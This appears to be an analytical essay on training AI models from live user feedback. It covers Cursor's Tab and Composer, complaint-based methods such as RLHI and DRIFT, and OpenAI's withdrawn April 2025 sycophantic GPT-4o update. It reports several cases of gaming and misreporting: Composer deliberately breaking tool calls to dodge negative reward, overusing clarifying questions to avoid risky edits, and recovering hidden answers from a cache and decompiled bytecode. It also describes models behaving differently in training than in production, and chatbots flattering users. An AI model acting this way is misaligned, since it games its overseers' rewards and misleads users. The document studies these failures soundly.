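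## Live training of a coding assistant

Programmers often find out within minutes whether code works, and they usually delete it if it doesn't. A coding assistant can therefore learn from a more informative reaction than a heart or another message. Cursor has described live training for Tab, its autocomplete model, and Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a whole request.

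### How Tab learned when to stay silent

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. Often nobody could guess what the programmer will do next, and a wrong suggestion distracts them, so the model needs to learn when to show nothing.

A filter can do this. Jackson and colleagues describe one that Parth Thakkar found in 2022 in GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant. It computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor preferred to train the policy itself to hold back. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

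$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 25%. The model never has to calculate $p$. If programmers accept a certain kind of suggestion 40% of the time, showing it earns 0.15 on average and training makes it more common. If they accept it 10% of the time, showing it loses 0.15 and training moves probability towards showing nothing.

Rewards of $1-\tau$ for an acceptance and $-\tau$ for a rejection set the threshold for showing a suggestion at an acceptance probability of $\tau$. Choosing $\tau$ means judging how annoying a bad suggestion is. At $\tau = 25\%$, three rejections cancel out one acceptance.

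To keep the data on-policy, Cursor has to release each checkpoint before it can compute the next step. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 steps a day.

The model that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of typing, they therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. If they had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would have accepted about 303 of the new model's 790, and rejections would have fallen from 700 to about 487.

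Making fewer suggestions can't easily explain the whole gain. Even if programmers would have rejected all the missing suggestions, removing them would have raised the acceptance rate by only about 27%. The remaining suggestions probably got better too, though Jackson and colleagues don't say what else differed between the two models.

### What an acceptance leaves out

Under the simplified reward, a closing bracket that programmers accept 95% of the time earns 0.70 on average, and a ten-line function accepted 45% of the time earns 0.20. A policy that has to choose between them learns to offer the bracket, even if the function would save far more work. Cursor's real reward accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the file and suggest more.

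GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Users told GitHub that acceptance rate didn't reflect what they needed. GitHub also began optimising for the number of accepted characters that stay in the code, and a new model raised that number by 20%.

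Training also requires a rule for what counts as a rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Tab's training that counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press the Tab key within ten seconds. Long suggestions take longer to read, so this rule probably penalises some that the programmer was still considering.

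GitHub used reinforcement learning without live rewards to train a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit. The rewards came from a grader that GitHub had designed to judge the quality of edits. The grader can score suggestions that no user has seen, so GitHub could train on a much larger set of unlabelled code. But if the grader misjudges some kinds of edits, no user's reaction corrects it during training.

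### Composer's five-hour cycle

Coding agents do most of their training in simulated environments, where the model works on a copy of a codebase and a program checks the result. Jackson and colleagues argue that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent, and that training on real sessions removes the errors a simulated user would introduce. This is a fair point, because simulated customers on τ-bench were much more patient than real ones. Simulators also can't correct behaviour that appears only outside them. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

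In March 2026 Cursor described the live cycle, which takes about five hours:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens.
2. Cursor's data systems convert those responses into rewards.
3. The trainer adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests for regressions, including CursorBench, the company's own programming benchmark.
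5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts collecting responses to it.

The rewards are noisy even though the data are almost entirely on-policy, so each update needs a large batch. The tests in the fourth step should catch a checkpoint that has become worse at programming, but they are less likely to catch one that has learned to exploit the reward, because it may still program just as well when there is nothing to exploit.

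Cursor tried the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test among people who use Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Jackson and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals, nor the baseline rates or user counts needed to calculate them. But chance is probably not the main worry. If 10% of follow-ups expressed dissatisfaction before and 9.7% did afterwards, about 70,000 independent messages in each group would be enough to distinguish that difference from zero. The messages aren't independent, because one person sends many of them, but a company that collects billions of tokens per cycle can collect several times that number.

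It is harder to tell whether the code improved. People may complain less only because the agent answers faster. The share of edits that stay in the code can also rise if the agent attempts fewer difficult edits, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many edits each version made.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor gives Tab a reward of zero for showing nothing, so that it holds back when a suggestion is unlikely to help. Composer twice learned to get a reward of zero in ways that Cursor had not intended.

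The first case involved tool calls, the structured commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to send an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward.

Some invented numbers show why this paid. Suppose a task earns +1 if the user keeps the result and −1 if not:

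| Chance of success | Average reward for a real attempt | Broken call, example discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |

With discarding, breaking the call is better than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

A discarded example causes no update, so training never reinforces the broken call directly. It spreads because training makes the alternative less likely. Suppose the model breaks the call on 10% of the hardest tasks. Of 100 such tasks, 90 are real attempts, with 18 successes and 72 failures, so the updates on balance make real attempts less likely. The probabilities have to add up to one, and broken calls gain what real attempts lose. For a policy whose only weight is the log-odds of breaking the call, the average push is

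$$0.1\times0.9\times\big(r_{\text{broken}}-r_{\text{real}}\big).$$

When broken calls are discarded, this is $0.09\times(0+0.6)=0.054$, so they become more common. If a broken call counts as −1 instead, it is $0.09\times(-1+0.6)=-0.036$, and they become rarer. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately", but the increase follows from the arithmetic without any intention.

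A baseline of −0.6 on these tasks would also remove the upward push, because real attempts would score no worse than the baseline. But a live trainer would need a good estimate of how hard each new request is.

Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company noticed it.

In the second, subtler case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. The behavior is hard to spot in any single conversation because Cursor does want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous. Users of Meta's chatbot caused the opposite problem, since they tended not to give a thumbs-up when the model asked a useful question.

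If an edit earns +1 or −1 and a question earns 0, the policy should ask only when an edit is more likely to fail than succeed. In Cursor's system, the shift towards questions continued past that point. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to a quirk in the reward function, which they don't describe, and say that the rate of editing would have dropped precipitously if they hadn't intervened. They caught the change by monitoring that rate and then modified the reward to stabilise it.

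Cursor doesn't give the new formula either. One possibility is a penalty for asking questions. If the penalty is $c$, asking earns more reward than editing only when the edit's chance of success is below $(1-c)/2$, so a penalty of 0.4 lowers the threshold from 50% to 30%. Too large a penalty would bring back the overeager editing that Cursor also wanted to avoid.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

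Jackson and colleagues concede that live training gives a policy more to exploit, since any stage between the user's reaction and the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that hacks are harder to get away with. In a simulator, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving". They see each attempted hack as, in effect, a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This is true by definition, but it doesn't address the possibility that the reward fails to capture what users want.

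The argument is strongest for faults that users notice right away. If the agent deletes the wrong file or writes code that won't run, the programmer undoes the change or complains, usually within the hour, and the next update penalizes the mistake.

Real work also removes some opportunities to cheat. To train a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from codebases and had the model rebuild them, using the codebase's own tests as the reward. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once found a leftover Python type-checking cache and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. Another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. These counted as cheating only because the model was supposed to solve the problem without the answer. Someone who had really lost the function would probably be glad to have it recovered this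 way. But Cursor caught both hacks with AI monitoring tools, without any users, which weakens the case against simulated training.

The two live cases give the argument less support than one might expect. Users may well have been annoyed when the agent broke its own tool calls, but their reactions were discarded along with those examples. The reward itself had encouraged the clarifying questions, and it was staff who noticed a falling average. Copilot's users did expose a bad measure, but they did so by complaining to GitHub about short suggestions, which the acceptance rate rewarded. Live use can reveal a hack to a company that watches for it, even when users' reactions fail to correct the policy.

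The argument fails for hidden and delayed faults. A programmer may keep code with a security hole, or a test that the agent has weakened until it passes, because nothing looks wrong. Suppose that users at first keep 90% of quick fixes and 85% of careful ones, but that 20% of the quick fixes they keep break within a month, compared with 2% of the careful ones. The early reward favours quick fixes, but after a month only 72% of all quick fixes have been kept and still work, compared with 83% of all careful ones.

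Waiting for the later result would correct the ranking, as hindsight ratings did for the shopping assistant, but it conflicts with frequent updating. With a new checkpoint every five hours, a bug found after three weeks came from a model that is now about 100 versions old. A company could keep the fast cycle for obvious faults and add a slower check of whether code from a month ago still works.

### Longer tasks and rarer verdicts

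Jackson and colleagues expect even the ordinary delay to grow, because agents increasingly work in the background and a user may return only every few hours. They argue that feedback then becomes rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result instead of one edit. That should make it harder for an agent to score well by asking questions to avoid risky edits, since the task would be left unfinished, but each judgment would also have to cover hundreds of steps.

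Cursor addressed this in Composer 2.5, released in May 2026. The model's attempts at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so if it calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on, the final reward barely changes. Cursor therefore trains the model with a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, much as OpenClaw-RL does with hints from a user's complaint. Cursor itself chooses what to correct, including bad tool calls, coding style and how the model communicates, so it can fix faults that no user has mentioned.

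In the same announcement, Cursor emphasizes synthetic tasks much more than live ones. It reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2 and doesn't mention the five-hour cycle. Later models use production data differently. Cursor and SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX, jointly trained Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, on data that included trillions of tokens from users' interactions with code and tools. A developer can train on such records long after the sessions end, without releasing a checkpoint to collect each batch.

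SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes using Grok 4.5 to regenerate the example solutions that the next version would imitate. Other models then checked these solutions and filtered out the bad ones before reinforcement learning began. Cursor says that Grok 4.7 had a longer training run on harder tasks that each took several hours. Live verdicts are scarcest for tasks that long, so the case for training on simulated tasks is also strongest there.

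### Whose sessions train the model

Programmers' sessions can contain their employer's code as well as their own. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says the company doesn't train on customer data when a setting called Privacy Mode is on. Otherwise, it may store code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a privacy policy that allows training on what users type and what the model suggests in cases that include the user explicitly agreeing to it or reporting the material, for example as feedback.

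According to Equal Experts' 2025 guide *Cursor*, Privacy Mode was on by default for business accounts, while people on free and individual plans had to turn it on. If that is still so, the live feedback comes mainly from individuals, whose projects and habits may differ from those of large companies. The default would also complicate a plan that Jackson and colleagues mention, to adapt Composer to particular organisations, because each organisation would first have to let Cursor train on its sessions.

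Other companies handle consent differently. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), users allow the company to train on their prompts, the surrounding code and the model's suggestions unless they opt out. This includes code from private repositories when users give it to an AI feature. Zed, which makes a rival editor, asks for consent one conversation at a time. Rating a response counts as opting in, and Zed doesn't store unrated conversations. This is easier to understand than a clause in the terms, but Zed gets data only from people who rate responses, and it has no record of suggestions that users kept or deleted without rating.

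Consent given to one company can also come to cover another. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had acquired it, and ConductAtlas found the same training clause in the version of the terms it saved on 9 September. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the editor has since been renamed Grok Build. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes a concern from before the sale was complete, when Cursor engineers were helping to build a personal agent for SpaceX's AI unit. An investigation doesn't establish that any such data reached SpaceX. But if confidential code does get into a training run, switching on Privacy Mode afterwards only stops further collection, and checkpoints already trained on that code are still influenced by it.

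## What user ratings reward, and the ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

People who ask a chatbot for advice or an explanation usually can't test the answer the way a programmer can run code, so their reaction depends more on how the answer reads. Much of the research on these reactions uses two public collections of about a million chats each. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the site that became Arena, and WildChat comes from a free service that gave people access to OpenAI's models in return for their conversations.

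### How often users say what they think

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. About a third of the remaining 223 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. In 37 cases the user rephrased the request, and in 24 they asked for something the answer had left out. In 18 they explained what was wrong, and in 13 they said only that something was wrong. The other nine were praise, which, unlike a complaint, can't get the user a better answer.

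Other studies also find more complaints than praise, but the ratio depends on what the researchers count. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted the messages in WildChat and found that users tried again with some feedback in 26.5% of them, while 1.25% were positive, a ratio of 21 to one. *WildFeedback* (2024), a dataset built from WildChat, labels users as satisfied or dissatisfied using criteria that GPT-4 derived from chats with thumbs ratings. It labels users dissatisfied in 12% of conversations and satisfied in 5%, a ratio of about two to one.

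Complaints are also concentrated in long conversations. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages in WildChat were new attempts with feedback. Satisfied users tend to leave, so a model trained on every message would learn disproportionately from conversations that were going badly.

Detecting feedback automatically adds more errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search the chats they had labelled by hand. It reported 134 cases of feedback, of which 58 were right, and missed 43 real ones. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) wrote a better prompt for a different model, but the model still classified only 55% of messages correctly as praise, complaint or neither.

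### What models gain from complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three small models on 8,448 responses that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained versions to the originals 69% to 81.5% of the time. But the originals had not been trained for conversation, so training on almost any decent responses might have helped as much.

Liu and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They took requests from the logs, had the stronger model GPT-4o-mini write new answers, and trained two 7-billion-parameter models to imitate them. In one version GPT-4o-mini saw the user's complaint about the original answer, and in another it saw only the request. They also used KTO to train the models directly on the praised and criticised responses. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, which contains longer and harder requests from real users. These are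 the scores after training on WildChat:

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised responses (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
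| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that hard requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess unstated wishes follows them less closely. Much of the improvement in the last three rows comes from imitating a stronger model, which a company couldn't do when training its best model.

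The judge may be part of the problem, because an answer that fixes what one user complained about can look worse to a judge that isn't shown the complaint. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a reward model preferred the answer written with the complaint to the one written without it 48% of the time when the model was shown the complaint, and 19% of the time when it wasn't.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this explanation by planting errors in good answers. In one example, they removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. A model then revised each answer, with or without a simulated user's comment on the error. They did the same with 1,000 real complaints. The last column covers only the cases that the model fixed with feedback and failed to fix without it,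 and shows how often Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the fixed answer:

| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

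The planted errors provide better evidence than the real complaints. The automatic check of whether the model had fixed the problem agreed closely with people on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on real complaints (0.24). Another limitation is that the experiment tested revisions rather than training. Still, it gives a good reason to distrust AI judges where users' feedback adds most. Gemini 3 Flash judged correctly 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only with a user's help, compared with 87.7% on those it could fix alone.

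### RLHI and DRIFT: learning from stored conversations

Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which Jin and colleagues developed at Meta, uses both complaints and users' histories. A language model first summarises each person's past chats in a *persona*, such as someone who wants figures and evidence. RLHI then builds pairs of responses in one of two ways:

- If the user tried again with feedback, the model rewrites its earlier response to take the feedback into account. The rewrite becomes the winner and the original the loser.
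- If there was no feedback, the model writes 64 responses, and a reward model that has read the persona picks the best and the worst.

DPO then trains the model on these pairs, with the persona in the prompt. To test the result, Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model judge how 100 WildChat users would have rated each new response compared with ChatGPT's original one. The trained models also had a persona to work from:

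| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Preferred to ChatGPT's response |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback | 47.3% |
| Trained with a reward model that ignores personas | 48.4% |
| RLHI, rewrites based on feedback | 54.9% |
| RLHI, reward model that uses personas | 52.5% |

About two thirds of the gain from rewrites therefore came without the user's feedback. On AlpacaEval 2, which has no user histories, training with the persona-based reward model led to a score of 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for the ordinary one. Ten people judged 50 responses each and preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. They didn't compare RLHI with the versions trained without user feedback, so their judgments don't show what the feedback contributed.

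The filter mattered most. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Training on rewrites raised the score on the user test by 23.4 points with this filter and by only 2.5 without it.

The complaints were also about answers that the trained model, Llama, had not written. WildChat's answers came from ChatGPT, and Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on them, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers. The users might not have complained about those answers.

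Because users rarely praise responses, *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its preference pairs from complaints. The rejected response in each pair is always one that dissatisfied a real user. The current policy writes the preferred response after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve, and nobody checks that it is better. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, the new policy writes new preferred responses, and the process repeats.

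The fixed losers are meant to keep the training signal strong. For a winner $a_w$ and a loser $a_l$, DPO moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(a_l\mid x)},$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the policy already favours the winner, relative to the reference model. If the policy writes both responses, they can become so similar that the last factor shrinks towards zero. An old response from another model stays different. The signal can still fade, because $1-\sigma(s)$ approaches zero once the policy clearly favours the winner. Wang and colleagues prove that the signal persists, but only by assuming that a minimum share of pairs remains informative.

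Two rounds of DRIFT training on about 11,000 conversations with dissatisfied users raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% after adjusting for length, so much of that gain came from longer answers. Two comparable methods that didn't use the answers users complained about as the fixed rejected examples gained less or got worse.

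The method did not require real complaints, though. Wang and colleagues also took the rejected answers from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplies the ratings. The 14-billion-parameter model then scored 59.3 on WildBench, compared with 58.3 using real complaints, and the smaller model scored 50.3, compared with 51.7. The pairing rule seems to matter more than whether a user or a model identified the bad answer.

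RLHI and DRIFT both learn from stored logs of finished conversations, so no user reacted to the new models during training. Jin and colleagues expect major gains from using RLHI in a live loop, but they haven't tested this.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which the community had blamed that person.

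Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects. In two of them, people imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in a Reddit dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, they described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the effect of the agreeable version on scales from 1 to 7:

| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
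|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave better ratings to the answers that made them less willing to apologise. A friendly tone made no difference to their judgement of the conflict. Participants who were told that a person had written the reply thought better of it, but it had the same influence on them. Participants often called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair", so they may not have realised that it was agreeing with them by default.

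The comparison exaggerates the choice that a developer faces. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot in the live chats had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and "morally unacceptable". Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of a hostile chatbot. There was no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as support. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the conflicts discussed in the live chats, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm because outsiders had judged those cases.

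A modest preference can have a large effect in training. If a developer rescales the quality ratings to run from 0 to 1 and uses them as the reward, the gap of 0.46 points in the live chats becomes 0.077. With a KL penalty of strength 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by $e^{0.077/0.05}$, or about 4.6.

Later work is consistent with these findings but less conclusive. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* reports that students who see their AI tutor as agreeable tend to depend more on AI and have less autonomy. This is only a correlation, and dependent students might seek out agreeable tutors or perceive them differently. *Characterizing the spiral*, on delusions associated with AI, cites evidence that people talk for longer when a chatbot endorses their delusions. This is also a correlation, but it suggests that rewarding continued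 conversation could favour such endorsement.

### Raters who want a worse model

Some users praise a model for breaking its rules. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In the conversations they read, people tended to praise the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many users used praise to try to *jailbreak* the model, or get it to ignore its safety training. These users may have cared only about the next answer, but a system that trains on user praise would learn from their praise too.

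A coordinated group can have far more influence than its size suggests, because most users don't vote. Suppose a share $p$ of honest voters prefers response A to response B, and the group casts a share $h$ of all votes, always for B. B wins the majority if

$$(1-h)\,p<\tfrac12,\qquad\text{or}\qquad h>1-\frac{1}{2p}.$$

If 60% of honest voters prefer A, the group needs just over a sixth of all votes to make B win. If ordinary users vote on 2% of comparisons and the group's members vote on all of them, about 0.4% of accounts is enough. Results on rare topics are easier to reverse because fewer people vote on them. If only 50 honest people have voted, 30 for A and 20 for B, 11 votes from the group would reverse the result. Limiting each account to the ordinary number of votes would raise the required share of accounts to just over a sixth, unless the group can easily open new accounts.

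The defences in these studies filter feedback by its content. Jin and colleagues' filter was partly meant to remove harmful feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model discard complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as a request to make a recipe vegan. The model kept 47.9% of complaints, and a human checker agreed with 86% of its decisions. Wang and colleagues tested the trained model instead, and found that DRIFT didn't make it more toxic or easier to jailbreak. These results suggest that filters can handle ordinary noise. None of the tests included raters who coordinated their votes or tried to get past the filter.

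Filtering with an AI judge can also reject good feedback. With real complaints, the judge preferred Gemini 3 Flash's corrected answer in only 34% of the cases where the model had needed the user's help. A company that trained only on the revisions this judge preferred would have discarded most of those corrections.

### The ChatGPT update

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch in ChatGPT. For each update, staff typically test many small changes to training separately, combine them in one model, and evaluate the result. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how one such update went wrong.

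The release began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users began baiting it. In a Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished, one asks whether they are among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replies that they might be closer to that than they realise.

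Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response to early use and feedback. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a post the next afternoon, quoted by Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

Before release, the results of OpenAI's offline tests, which cover skills such as maths and coding as well as personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the other results and released the model because of the positive signals from users.

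None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, prohibited flattering users. The A/B test could not easily detect it either, because it measured thumbs up and down, choices between two responses, and patterns of use, and the update had added a reward based on thumbs up and down. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that counts those ratings. For the same reason, the shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings looked as good as its rival until customers found out what they had bought.

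### What the case establishes

OpenAI's explanation became more cautious within days. VentureBeat (2025) dates the first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to the night of 29 April. In it, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model overly supportive. The fuller account of 2 May lists several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

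In its fuller account, OpenAI stated as fact that the update added a reward based on thumbs up and down, and described the tests, the testers' doubts and the decision to release, but it was more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought that thumbs data had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of users make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

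A simple example shows how changes could look harmless separately and still cause trouble together. Suppose an honest answer's reward is 0.25 higher than a flattering one's, both are equally likely under the reference policy, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.05. Each of three changes reduces the honest answer's lead by 0.10:

| Number of changes | Honest answer's lead | What the optimal policy does |
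|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | Gives the honest answer 148 times as often |
| 1 | 0.15 | Gives the honest answer 20 times as often |
| 2 | 0.05 | Gives the honest answer 2.7 times as often |
| 3 | −0.05 | Gives the flattering answer 2.7 times as often |

To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to compare sycophancy in two models that differ only in whether they were trained with it. It has not published such a comparison. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but if those tests didn't measure sycophancy, they couldn't have shown which change increased it. OpenAI also didn't say how it converted thumbs into a reward or how much weight it gave that reward.

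Two other facts suggest that the thumbs reward was not the only source of sycophancy. The flattering replies in Cheng and colleagues' imagined conflicts came from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, five months before the update. And according to the Wall Street Journal, GPT-4o remained sycophantic after the rollback. People involved in its training told the newspaper that earlier updates were also trained on millions of comparisons in which users chose between slightly different answers. Users could have favoured agreeable answers in those comparisons too, but paid raters and people who write training examples may also prefer agreement.

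The case is therefore good evidence that a company can release a harmful model when its users' ratings look good, but weaker evidence about thumbs ratings in particular. Meta's trial of heart reactions isolates the effect of a user signal much better, because the three versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

In its first account, OpenAI said that it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users more control over ChatGPT's personality. The second account added changes to the launch process:

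- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if A/B results are good.
- The tests before release include sycophancy.
- Expert testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first of these addresses the decision that went wrong in April. The promise about long-term satisfaction addresses the reward itself but is harder to keep, because OpenAI would have to wait for the outcome and work out which responses had contributed to it. Long-term satisfaction can also be a misleading measure if people become attached to a model that harms them.

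GPT-4o's history illustrates that difficulty. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users objected so strongly that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. In October, Altman said that some users really loved the model and that it was causing others harm they didn't want. OpenAI retired it on 13 February 2026, citing low use. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

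By then, a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. These are allegations, and they concern months of use, so they don't show what the April update did. Other users credited GPT-4o with helping them, including one who said it had talked him out of suicide.

OpenAI has at least partly kept its promise of more control over personality. Newer versions let people adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI says it has also improved how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress. The Wall Street Journal's report doesn't say whether the company has held back a release because of sycophancy, or how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now have in training.

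Commercial pressure to please users has continued. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that product head Nick Turley declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because of competition. GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and OpenAI wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A model can be warm without being sycophantic, but the number of daily users doesn't measure the difference.
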